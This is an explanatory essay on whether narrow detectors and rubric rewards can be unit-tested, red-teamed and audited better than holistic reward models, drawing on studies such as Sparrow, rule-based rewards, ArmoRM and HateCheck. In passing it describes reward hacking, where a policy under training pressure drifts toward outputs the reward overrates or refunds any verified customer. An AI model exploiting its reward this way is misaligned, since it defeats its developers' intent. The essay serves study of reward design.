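# Whether Narrow Detectors Can Be Tested and Audited Better Than a Holistic Reward Model

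## Reward models, narrow detectors and what an audit checks

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the policy, by scoring its behaviour and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. No instrument measures whether a language model's answer helped the person who asked, so developers have to build the reward themselves. They have two main ways to do this. The first is a holistic reward model, a single learned model that gives a whole output one score for overall quality. The second is a set of narrow detectors, each of which classifies the output on one yes-or-no question, with a formula that combines the results into a score.

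A common argument for narrow detectors combines several claims, and some can be false even if others are true. The claims are that small questions have clear answers, that people can therefore test, attack and inspect the detectors that answer them, and that a reward built from well-inspected detectors deserves more trust than a single opaque number.

### How a reward trains a policy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the basic training loop using a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step, it reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It earns 1 point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and nothing otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random. Turning the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm earns more points, so over many rounds the thermostat learns to do that without being given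 a rule. It learns whatever behaviour is rewarded, so if its thermometer hung beside the heater, it would learn to keep the thermometer at 70 degrees while the room stayed cold.

With a language model the loop has the same shape. The policy receives a prompt and writes several responses, the reward scores each of them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the words of the better-scoring responses become more likely. The model starts out competent from earlier training, though, and the score usually arrives once, for the response as a whole. Since the score only stands in for what people want, trainers often add a penalty that holds the policy near its starting point. As Lambert writes it, the policy then maximises

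$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the second term measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A larger $\beta$ keeps it closer.

In the medical-advice experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), each training run had 300 steps, and each step used 64 prompts with 8 responses per prompt. That makes about 150,000 scored responses per run, far more than any person will read. Over so many attempts, a policy tends to move towards outputs that the reward overrates, a tendency called training pressure.

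### One score, learned from comparisons

The usual training data for a holistic reward model are comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The model then learns scores that predict those choices, through a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split between two responses, and a 2-point lead predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time. The reward model is usually a language model with one small layer added at the end, which converts the language model's internal state after the last word into a single score.

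The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A score of 3.1 for one transcript therefore means nothing in isolation. A tester can't mark it right or wrong, but can check whether the model ranks pairs of responses the way people do. The score also doesn't include the reasons for it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to this kind of training, says that "a single number hides everything about how it was earned".

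### A reward put together from detectors

A predicate is the yes-or-no question that a detector answers. Even a clear predicate can have a bad detector. The detector may be a few lines of code, a trained classifier, or a judge, which is a language model prompted to give verdicts. A predicate written in ordinary language as one item on a checklist is a criterion, and the checklist is a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, calls such items atomic, meaning that the judge decides "whether" an item is met and never "how much".

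The simplest way to combine verdicts is a weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the standard form:

$$R = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the judge finds criterion $i$ true of the response and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is its weight, which is negative for things the response should avoid. The division and clipping keep the reward between 0 and 1. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this explicit aggregation and compares it with implicit aggregation, where one judge receives the whole checklist and returns one overall score. The implicit version is still a holistic verdict, so using a rubric does not by itself make a reward narrow.

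A sum does not reflect the order of events. Researchers use temporal rules to capture order, and the best-known device for these rules is the reward machine. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a small finite-state machine that outputs rewards. At every step, a labelling function identifies which predicates are currently true, and the machine changes state accordingly. In the paper's running example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. Picking up coffee moves the machine from its first state to its second, and reaching the office in the second state gives a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the episode with no reward.

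In that toy building, the labelling function only has to look up which square the robot is on. Elsewhere it consists of detectors that make mistakes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that one early mistake can carry forward through every later state. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to do the labelling from camera images. They measure, for each predicate separately, how often the model reports it when it is true and how often when it is false.

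### The refund desk

Take a company whose customer-service agent looks up accounts, issues refunds and writes to customers. The company scores it with three detectors: was the customer's identity verified, was a refund issued, and was private data disclosed? Two rules connect them. There must be no refund before verification, and the agent must never disclose. With $v$, $f$ and $d$ for the three predicates, temporal logic puts both rules in one line:

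$$\square\,\neg d \;\wedge\; (\neg f \;\mathcal{W}\; v)$$

In words, $d$ is never true, and $f$ stays false until $v$ is true, or forever if $v$ never is. The alternative design is a single holistic reward model that reads the whole transcript and returns a score.

Real deployments and benchmarks have rules much like these. The retail policy in *τ-bench* (2024), a common benchmark for such agents, is reproduced in full in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026). The policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer by email, or by name and zip code, even when the customer has already supplied a user ID. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats that requirement as a rule about the order of actions, so checking a single action can't show whether the agent followed it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using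 LLM Agents* (2026) includes a rule similar to the ban on disclosure. In that paper, a refund agent finds internal risk flags on a customer's file and must refuse the refund without revealing them.

To see how the two formulas differ, suppose the weighted sum gives +1 for verification, +1 for a refund and −1 for disclosure, while the reward machine gives 1 if a conversation ends with a refund made after verification and nothing was disclosed, and 0 otherwise. If every detector is right, four conversations score as follows.

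| What the agent does | Verified | Refund | Disclosed | Weighted sum | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifies, then refunds | yes | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| Refunds, then verifies | yes | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| Verifies, refunds, then reads out an internal fraud note | yes | yes | yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Apologises and does nothing | no | no | no | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum gives full marks to the agent that issues the refund before verifying identity. The company could fix this by changing the predicate to "was identity verified before any refund?", but the detector would then have to determine the order of events, which is harder and can go wrong in more ways.

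Neither formula depends on whether the customer was owed any money. A support-desk testbed in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) has a fuller written procedure: the agent must also read the returns policy, confirm eligibility, refund exactly the authorised amount, and escalate the case if the customer does not qualify. The three detectors check none of these steps. Training would widen this coverage gap, because an agent rewarded for refunds has an incentive to refund anyone it has verified. A holistic reward model that reads the transcript might mark down an undeserved refund if the people who compared transcripts cared about it, but it might also miss it, and we can't tell which from its design.

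### False passes, false alarms and what an audit adds

A detector or reward model can make a false pass, where it accepts an output that breaks the requirement, or a false alarm, where it rejects an output that meets it. In statistical terms, sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that the checker catches, or one minus the false-pass rate. Specificity is the share of good outputs that it accepts, or one minus the false-alarm rate.

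Reporting only a judge's detection rate or only its false-alarm rate can badly mislead, as Mohammadi shows. He put single faults into correct support-desk runs and gave several judges 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones. A judge built on a small 8-billion-parameter model caught 99% of the faults but also flagged all 100 clean runs. A 14-billion-parameter model given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply caught 61% and flagged 33 clean runs. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it caught 86% and flagged none. A judge that sees only the final reply can miss a skipped eligibility check, because the message to the customer can be identical whether or not the agent did the check.

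On the refund desk, the effect of a detector's error depends on what it detects. A mistaken "yes" from the identity detector is a false pass because it lets an unverified refund through, while a mistaken "yes" from the disclosure detector is a false alarm. A refund is neither good nor bad in itself, but if the refund detector misses one that came too early, the rule about order can't flag the violation.

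To test a checker, people label a set of outputs with the correct verdicts, called gold labels, then run the checker on those outputs and count its errors. The smallest such test is a unit test, which programmers have long used on ordinary code. It has one input and one expected answer, and it reruns automatically after every change. A unit test for the identity detector might use a transcript in which the customer gives the wrong zip code and the agent continues anyway, with "not verified" as the expected answer.

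Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures, usually in the policy. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues showed participants one rule at a time and asked them to talk Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent, into breaking it. Participants succeeded in 8% of conversations. To red-team a detector for private data, an attacker looks for a transcript that discloses such data but that the detector fails to flag. Interpretability researchers study a model's parameters and internal activations to try to explain how it arrives at a verdict.

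An audit uses all of this as evidence for or against a stated claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines audits of whole companies as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus evaluation against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. An audit of a reward is narrower. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes it as mainly checking whether a high reward reflects good work or the exploitation of some accidental regularity in the scoring. An auditor at the refund desk would want claims specific enough to be proved false, such as that the identity detector passes fewer than one unverified customer in 200. The auditor would also want logs of whole conversations, because the scores alone cannot show how the agent earned them.

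### The argument as five premises

Spelled out, the case for detectors needs all of the following.

1. A detector's question has a checkable answer, so people can test the detector against gold labels.
2. Attackers can aim at one detector at a time, and they find more of its faults that way.
3. The inside of a detector is easier to read than the inside of a model that judges overall quality.
4. When every detector has passed its audit, the reward built from them is sound as well.
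5. What the audit found remains true after a policy has trained on the reward.

The claims about testing, attacking and reading usually come from advocates of narrow detectors. Glaese and colleagues made the first two early, saying that separate rules let them collect targeted judgements, train a classifier to predict violations of a given rule, and direct human attackers at particular weaknesses. But they kept the holistic score, training Sparrow on both its rule classifier and models of overall human preference, and they said their 23 rules were not comprehensive. OpenAI's later rule-based rewards and much of the rubric literature since use the same reasoning. Chen and colleagues say that independently verifiable criteria make evaluation harder to game, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes criterion-based rewards as interpretable and less prone to over-optimization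 than holistic preference models.

In this literature, "interpretable" can describe either a reward's printed verdicts or the internals of the model that produces them. A person can read a rubric reward line by line and see which criteria it counted as met, which is an advantage over a bare score. But the judge behind each verdict may be a language model as large and obscure as any holistic reward model. Its internals may even be harder to analyse, because a prompted judge is a text generator. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, argues that a single-score model is in several respects easier to analyse than an ordinary text generator, because everything inside the single-score model leads to one number along one known direction.

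The claims about assembly and training are mostly implicit, and there is reason to doubt both. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, splitting quality into criteria is easy and "recomposing criteria into quality is where rubric rewards fail". Brundage and colleagues, writing about audits in general, warn against judging a component in isolation and treating the result as a verdict on the system. They add that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. When detectors supply the reward, the policy changes at every training step, toward whatever the detectors score highly. A holistic reward model has the same problem during training, but it has no separate verdicts to combine, so the question of whether sound parts make a sound whole doesn't arise.

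## Three meanings of "narrow": the question, the input and the model

Advocates of narrow detectors use the word "narrow" for three properties. A detector has a narrow question if people who know the definition can look at an output and agree on the answer. It has a restricted input if it reads only a few fixed facts about the output. It is a small model if it has so few parameters, or so few lines of code, that a person could follow how it reaches a verdict.

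Each property supports a different part of the argument. Unit tests need a narrow question because the tester has to write down the right answer in advance. Attackers also need one to tell whether they have fooled the detector. Reading the detector's internals requires a small model. A restricted input lets the tester check every possible input. For example, a detector that reads five yes-or-no fields has only $2^5 = 32$ possible inputs. A transcript of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has $10^{4000}$ possible versions, so any test suite covers only a tiny fraction of them.

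The company with the refund desk could build any of these four checkers:

| Checker | Narrow question | Restricted input | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that reads the "identity verified" field in the log | yes | yes | yes |
| Large language model that reads the whole transcript and answers whether the agent verified the customer | yes | no | no |
| The same model, given only five yes-or-no fields from the log | yes | yes | no |
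| Formula that predicts customer satisfaction from refund size and waiting time | no | yes | yes |

The language model in the third row may have hundreds of billions of parameters, but 32 runs would show all its verdicts, provided it always gives the same answer to the same input. The formula in the last row is in effect a tiny holistic reward model, and an auditor could read it far more easily than the language model in the second row.

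Restricting the input has drawbacks, though. Something has to fill in the five fields, and if another language model does so by reading the transcript, that model still takes open-ended input. The restriction can also remove the evidence, as it did for Mohammadi's judge that saw only the final reply.

### What makes a question narrow

Whether people agree on the answer is a better sign of a narrow question than whether it has a yes-or-no form, and researchers can measure it. "Was this a good reply?" is a yes-or-no question, but people will disagree about the answer.

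DeepMind's Sparrow was an early example of judging rule by rule. Its 23 rules mostly cover one kind of behaviour each, such as making threats or offering financial advice. Glaese and colleagues had raters judge the same dialogues against the specific rules about harm and against one general rule against harmful statements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.53 on whether the agent had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one. Even 0.53 leaves a lot of disagreement, which carries over into any gold labels that come from such ratings.

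Classifiers also did better with specific rules. Trained on the same dialogues, a classifier that checked each rule separately scored 0.85, and one that made a single judgment about the whole dialogue scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a classifier rates a random rule-breaking dialogue as more likely to break the rules than a random rule-following one. The two classifiers also had different designs, so the narrower questions may not explain the whole difference.

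Sparrow uses one model with 70 billion parameters for all 23 rules, rather than a separate detector for each. The model takes the dialogue and the text of a rule as input and estimates the probability that the agent broke that rule. The questions are fairly narrow, but the input is open-ended and the model is very large. The specific rules also left out some harms, which appeared in at least 19 of the 566 dialogues where people tried to make the agent break the general rule.

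*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports a similar difference between criteria for language-model judges. The judges agreed fairly well, even across languages, on explicit signals such as whether a reply to a violent request was a refusal. They agreed less on other safety criteria, some of which may be too loosely defined for any judge to apply consistently.

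### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) explains a reward that OpenAI built from narrow questions on a larger scale. OpenAI wanted a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests in the right tone and still answers harmless requests that only sound dangerous. Human raters sometimes taught it the wrong thing. For example, when ranking replies to messages about self-harm, some favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

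The system starts with 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as that it contains a short apology or uses judgmental language about the request. A language model, the grader, receives the conversation, a description of the policy and a few worked examples, and answers yes or no to one proposition. The system uses the probability that the grader assigns to "yes" as a number, or feature, so a less certain yes counts for less.

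Other features combine the propositions into five classes of reply. When a request calls for a flat refusal, for example, the ideal reply contains only a brief apology and a statement that the assistant can't help, while a judgmental refusal is unacceptable. For each class, the system multiplies the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then rescales the five results so that they add up to 1. A flat refusal has 20 features, 15 from single propositions and five from the classes.

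The total reward adds a weighted sum of these features to the score from an ordinary reward model:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

$p$ is the prompt, $c$ is the reply, $\phi_i$ are the features and $w_i$ their weights. The detectors supply only part of the reward, and the rest comes from $R_{\text{rm}}$, a holistic reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness. When the researchers dropped $R_{\text{rm}}$ for safety-related prompts, the policy refused harmless requests slightly more often. They expect explicit rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, and suggest leaving qualities like coherence to human preference data.

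The researchers labelled by hand which propositions were true of each of 518 replies, then rewrote the grader's instructions until its answers matched the labels well. By their count, Sparrow had needed more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations. To set the weights, they had a language model write four replies to specification for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that should be refused, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one reply that supplied the forbidden content. The researchers already knew the right ranking, so they fitted the weights to make each better reply outscore each worse one, ideally by at least 1 point. With so few weights, this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

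They then trained three policies and had members of the research team judge the replies without knowing which policy had written them:

| What the policy trained on | Avoided unsafe content | Avoided needless refusals | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness plus human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness plus rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

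The middle row was worse at first. The first policy trained on human safety comparisons refused every harmless request in the evaluation, because people had preferred a real answer to a needless refusal in too few of the comparisons. The researchers repaired the data by hand and trained again, so holistic reward models can be fixed too. But they found this fault only after a full training run, whereas checking a detector against gold labels can reveal that it is bad before training starts.

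### A narrow question can need a large model

Mu and colleagues also tried graders of four sizes. The largest was comparable in size to GPT-4, and the others used roughly 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% as much training compute. The table gives their accuracy on the hand-labelled replies, for all 21 propositions together and for six of them individually.

| Proposition | Extra small | Small | Medium | Large |
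|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all propositions | 43.78% | 68.05% | 74.84% | 93.63% |
| Uses threatening language | 2.85% | 97.61% | 97.67% | 99.60% |
| States an inability to comply | 5.64% | 94.41% | 29.07% | 98.29% |
| Contains a short apology | 38.46% | 60.86% | 66.89% | 90.87% |
| Adds content beyond a brief refusal | 91.67% | 8.15% | 10.14% | 88.81% |
| Suggests specific solutions | 54.39% | 45.69% | 53.78% | 86.21% |
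| Gives a complete and accurate response | 37.02% | 61.81% | 64.64% | 82.90% |

Only the largest grader was right more than 67% of the time, even on a question as simple as whether a reply contains a short apology. A narrow question may therefore need a large model to answer it. Such a detector is easy to unit test, but its internal workings are hard to interpret.

The small graders' scores vary erratically. For 11 of the 21 propositions, the accuracies of the two smallest graders add up to within one point of 100%. We'd expect this if one grader gave nearly every reply the same verdict and the other gave the opposite one. This also makes some of the high scores less impressive. Threats seem to be rare in the labelled replies, so a grader that never detected one would still be right about 97% of the time. The largest grader's 99.60% accuracy on threats is only slightly better. On added content,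 the largest grader did worse than the smallest.

These accuracies probably overstate how well the graders perform, because the researchers had tuned the instructions on the same labelled replies. The largest model may have benefited most, since they used it for their main results.

The reward could still rank replies well when the grader's verdicts were poor. With the smallest grader, the total reward ranked a worse reply above the ideal one in 32.67% of comparisons for requests that the chatbot should answer, but in only 5.18% for requests that it should flatly refuse. With the largest grader, the rates were 1.52% and 0.28%. One likely reason the reward can tolerate poor verdicts is that its formula uses the grader's probabilities instead. A grader that always favours yes can still be useful if it gives yes a higher probability when yes is correct, and the fitted weights can correct for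 the bias.

The size needed for good verdicts may have fallen since then. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested models that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On yes-or-no criteria, one of them, Perplexity's 27-billion-parameter Decider, agreed with human labels 80.3% of the time for chemistry answers and 75.4% for chatbot replies to health questions. Three general-purpose language models scored 76.1% to 79.2% on the first set and 70.4% to 79.6% on the second. Across the whole study, the language models cost at least 18 times as much to run as the Decider, but the Decider still has far too many parameters for a person to read. It is also a weak check on the language models, because when it was confidently wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 86.5% of the time, compared with the 47.9% that independent errors would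 produce.

### Broad, compound and literal questions

The largest grader was least accurate on the proposition "helpful", which is true when a reply "provides a complete and accurate response to the request". It got this proposition wrong 17% of the time, compared with an average of about 6% across propositions. People can argue about whether almost any long answer is complete, and judging its accuracy requires knowing the truth about whatever the user asked. A holistic reward model has to make a very similar judgment. But "helpful" is listed in the same format as the proposition about apologies, so an auditor who checked only the format would miss the difference between them.

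"Complete and accurate" is also a compound criterion, because it joins two questions with "and". Compound criteria aren't always broad. "The agent verified the customer and refunded the authorised amount" has a clear answer for any transcript, so a tester can write unit tests for it. But a "no" doesn't show whether the agent skipped the verification or refunded the wrong amount. Splitting the criterion in two solves this, but splitting "complete and accurate" leaves two questions that are still broad.

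A regular expression, by contrast, is simple but accepts any text as input. It is a short pattern that a program searches for, such as three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits, the format of a US social security number. A person can read the whole pattern. Even with unrestricted input, a simple enough detector can be checked exhaustively. A basic regular expression is equivalent to a machine with a small, fixed number of states, and by going through those states, a program can prove facts about every possible text at once.

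But the proof only covers the pattern. If the company uses this expression to detect disclosures of private data, it will miss a number that the agent spells out in words and flag a part number that has the same format. To find these errors, a tester needs gold labels for whether private data was disclosed, not just whether the text matches the pattern.

### ArmoRM: 19 labels on one network

A probe may have only a few thousand parameters, but it reads the internal activations of a much larger model and can't work without them. ArmoRM, an openly available reward model, consists largely of such probes. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was built. The researchers froze an 8-billion-parameter network that already worked as a holistic reward model, then added a single linear layer that reads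 19 scores from the network's final activations. Each score uses 4,096 weights, so the whole layer has about 78,000.

An auditor could print all of a probe's weights, but each one multiplies an activation computed by the large network. An auditor who doesn't know what that activation represents can learn very little from the weight. Understanding the whole detector therefore requires understanding the network too, however accurate the probe is.

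The labels don't guarantee narrow questions either. They include correctness, verbosity, code readability and safety, but also "overall-score" and "overall-quality", which are holistic. The safety label came from true-or-false data, and the rest from ratings on a scale. A second small network uses the prompt to set each score's weight, so that safety can count for more in a dangerous request than in a maths problem.

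Wang and colleagues argue that separate scores help people catch biases. For instance, the scores could show that 60% of a high reward came from length and only 40% from helpfulness. This works only if the helpfulness score measures helpfulness. The researchers found that most of the scores correlated with verbosity, so they subtracted enough of the verbosity score from each of the others to bring the correlation to zero on a reference dataset. This corrects for length but doesn't establish what the adjusted scores measure.

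No published test seems to have checked all 19 scores against their labels. The closest, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), examined Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a much larger model that also gives separate scores. It compared the model's correctness and verbosity scores on short and long versions of right and wrong answers. A good correctness score would rank right answers above wrong ones at either length. The model's score clearly did so only for safety prompts, where the contrast was often between a refusal and harmful instructions. In maths and code, the correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so they were a poor guide to which answers were right.

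Evidence is mixed on how separate ArmoRM's judgements are inside the model. *reward-lens* compared the directions in its activations that correspond to helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The similarity between pairs ranged from 0.341 to 0.954, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. However, the four qualities drew on more distinct sets of components in ArmoRM than in a comparable single-score model.

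Sharing a network can make labelled scores more accurate, but an auditor then can't treat them as independent evidence about a response. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained attribute scores and an overall preference score on one network. In one experiment, this raised the attribute scores' result on RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better response, from 66.0 to 79.9. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a high overall score guarantees a minimum average for the attributes.

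Prompted judges can have the same weakness. In what psychologists call a halo effect, a general impression colours someone's ratings of separate traits. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in 12 language models that scored several traits of the same essays. After subtracting the score that a statistical model predicted for each trait, the remainders for different traits still had an average correlation of 0.264. Some trained human raters showed almost no halo on this measure, while others showed about as much as the models. A rubric with 20 criteria may therefore produce fewer than 20 separate judgements if one model answers them all.

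## Unit tests for a detector: right answers, test suites and sample sizes

When the predicate is clear, a tester can write the expected answer to a unit test before running the detector. Suppose the refund desk counts customers as verified once they give a name and zip code that match the account. A tester writes a transcript in which both match and expects "verified", then changes one digit of the zip code and expects "not verified".

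Writing such pairs can also expose gaps in the rule. For example, the rule may leave unclear whether an agent has verified a customer if the agent reads the zip code aloud and the customer only says yes. The company has to decide this before the tester can fill in the expected answer. Otherwise a language model will decide it, perhaps differently from one transcript to the next.

A holistic reward model can also fail a test written in advance, such as a requirement that it score one transcript above another. With a predicate, each transcript also has its own right answer.

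### What two early test suites found

Programmers have long tested software one behaviour at a time. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought the practice to language classifiers with a tool called CheckList, which has three kinds of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple examples with known answers, all aimed at one skill, such as understanding negation.
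- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as a person's name, and fails if the verdict changes.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make the tweet look more positive.

Invariance and directional tests need no gold labels, because they compare two verdicts from the same model. They would also work on a holistic reward model.

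Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, that classified film reviews as positive or negative. On held-out data, meaning examples kept back from training, the models were 92.7% and 94.8% accurate. They also did well on the held-out sentences that contained a negation. They did much worse on some simple negations that the researchers wrote from templates:

| Sentences with negation | BERT errors | RoBERTa errors |
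|---|---|---|
| Held-out sentences from film reviews | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Negated praise with neutral words in between | 74.0% | 30.2% |

Commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed at least 90% of the cases in each of the last two rows. Microsoft's team then spent about five hours with CheckList and found many bugs it hadn't known about, although it already tested the product extensively. In a separate trial, 18 practitioners had two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Those who had CheckList's list of skills found 5.5, and those who also had its templates found 6.2.

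These models had no separate parts for negation or names. The testers checked each skill separately on the whole model, so this kind of testing requires known answers but not a system built from small detectors.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HATECHECK*, a test suite for a single predicate, whether a message is hateful. A message counts as hateful if it abuses a protected group or abuses people for belonging to one. They interviewed 21 staff at 16 organisations that work on online hate, partly about what moderation systems get wrong. From these interviews and earlier research they chose 29 tests, 18 with hateful messages and 11 with harmless ones. Each harmless message changes as few words as possible in a hateful one to reverse the right answer, such as replacing "hate" with "love" in a sentence about immigrants.

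Five trained annotators labelled each of the 3,901 draft test cases. On 99.4% of them, at least four annotators agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed the other 22 and all cases made from the same templates, which left 3,728. They had already excluded humour, because whether a joke is hateful depends too much on people's values for a clear gold label.

The table gives the accuracy of two commercial products on these cases, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw and SiftNinja from Two Hat.

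| HateCheck cases | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|
| All hateful messages | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All harmless messages | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| Harmless: negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Harmless: quotes hate in order to condemn it | 15.6% | 79.8% |

Perspective seems to have reacted to hostile words regardless of how the sentence used them. SiftNinja scored 96.2% because it labeled nearly everything harmless, which a tester could have mistaken for skill without the contrasting hateful messages. Two research classifiers, close to the best of their time, got about 12% of the negated hate right. One of them was also right on only 35% of the template cases about women, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the six other groups.

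A model that passes all these tests may still be poor, because a suite covers only the faults its writers thought of. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on a test shows only that the model lacks one particular weakness. HateCheck, for example, has no messages whose meaning depends on an earlier one, so a classifier could pass every test and still misread conversations. Ribeiro and colleagues give the same warning about their fairness checks, which the commercial systems passed.

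### How well judges apply a single criterion

Both suites tested classifiers much weaker than today's language models. Recent studies mostly compare prompted judges' verdicts on ordinary outputs with people's.

A large set of such verdicts comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 physician verdicts on 34 of the criteria and reports that GPT-4.1, the benchmark's grader, reaches a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. A grader's F1 for a verdict is high only if it finds most of the replies that deserve that verdict and rarely gives it to others. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them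 that often but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the check on 3,000 of the graded examples and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 against physicians and 0.681 for physicians against one another. The grader is therefore about as good as another physician, but physicians are not very consistent on these criteria.

Smaller studies give similar results for other judges. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed 86.7% of the time on whether a reply committed a given violation, while pairs of annotators agreed 88.9% of the time. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the judge that supplied the training rewards matched the verdicts of two of the paper's authors on 89.3% of 664 rubric items. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), which used only 24 explanations of software failures, reports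 accuracies of 74% to 88% on criteria about causes and fixes but about 58% on brevity, which people also disagreed about more.

A single accuracy figure can hide a large difference between the rates of two kinds of error. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, wrote 100 artificial chatbot conversations with known labels and had Gemini 3 Flash judge them. On response length, the judge was right 81% of the time, but it recognised 70% of the replies that were too brief and only 14% of those that were too long. The 14% is a rough figure because there were so few conversations, but it would still show a company that wanted to penalise long-winded replies that this judge misses most of them.

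The wording of the judge's instructions also affects test results. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran five judges on HealthBench criteria with two sets of instructions. The benchmark's official grading template gave a macro F1 0.062 lower than a version that simply presented the criterion. The prompt is therefore part of the detector, and a test result applies only to the model and prompt that were tested together.

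### When people disagree about the answer

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) appears to be strong evidence for judging one criterion at a time. In the study, language models graded 631 German student essays in economics and medicine that two to five people had already graded. When a model replaced one of the human raters, the group still agreed as well as before on 91 of 103 criteria.

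But a criterion counted towards the 91 if any one combination of model and prompt could replace any one rater. Agreement held in only 14.6% of all the combinations tried. Eight of the 103 criteria were also averages of the others. The study had no gold labels, so it measured whether a model's ratings fitted in with the group's. Baumartz and colleagues point out that the models matched people more easily where people agreed less.

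Raters often disagreed, even on yes-or-no questions. When they judged whether a student had reached a clear conclusion in an economics task, their agreement was 0.035 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.97 when they only had to check whether a student had listed a particular emergency measure in response to a question about breathing trouble on Mount Everest. Only 37 of the 103 criteria reached a level of agreement that the researchers consider at least tentatively acceptable.

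Raters agreed more on the average of all the criteria than on most individual criteria. For the task with the disputed conclusions, agreement on the average was 0.653. Raters' disagreements on separate criteria partly cancelled out, so an average can be fairly reliable even when many of its components are not. This weakens the case for judging a rubric reward by its individual verdicts. It is weaker evidence about holistic reward models, because raters gave no overall impression and the average was calculated from their separate ratings.

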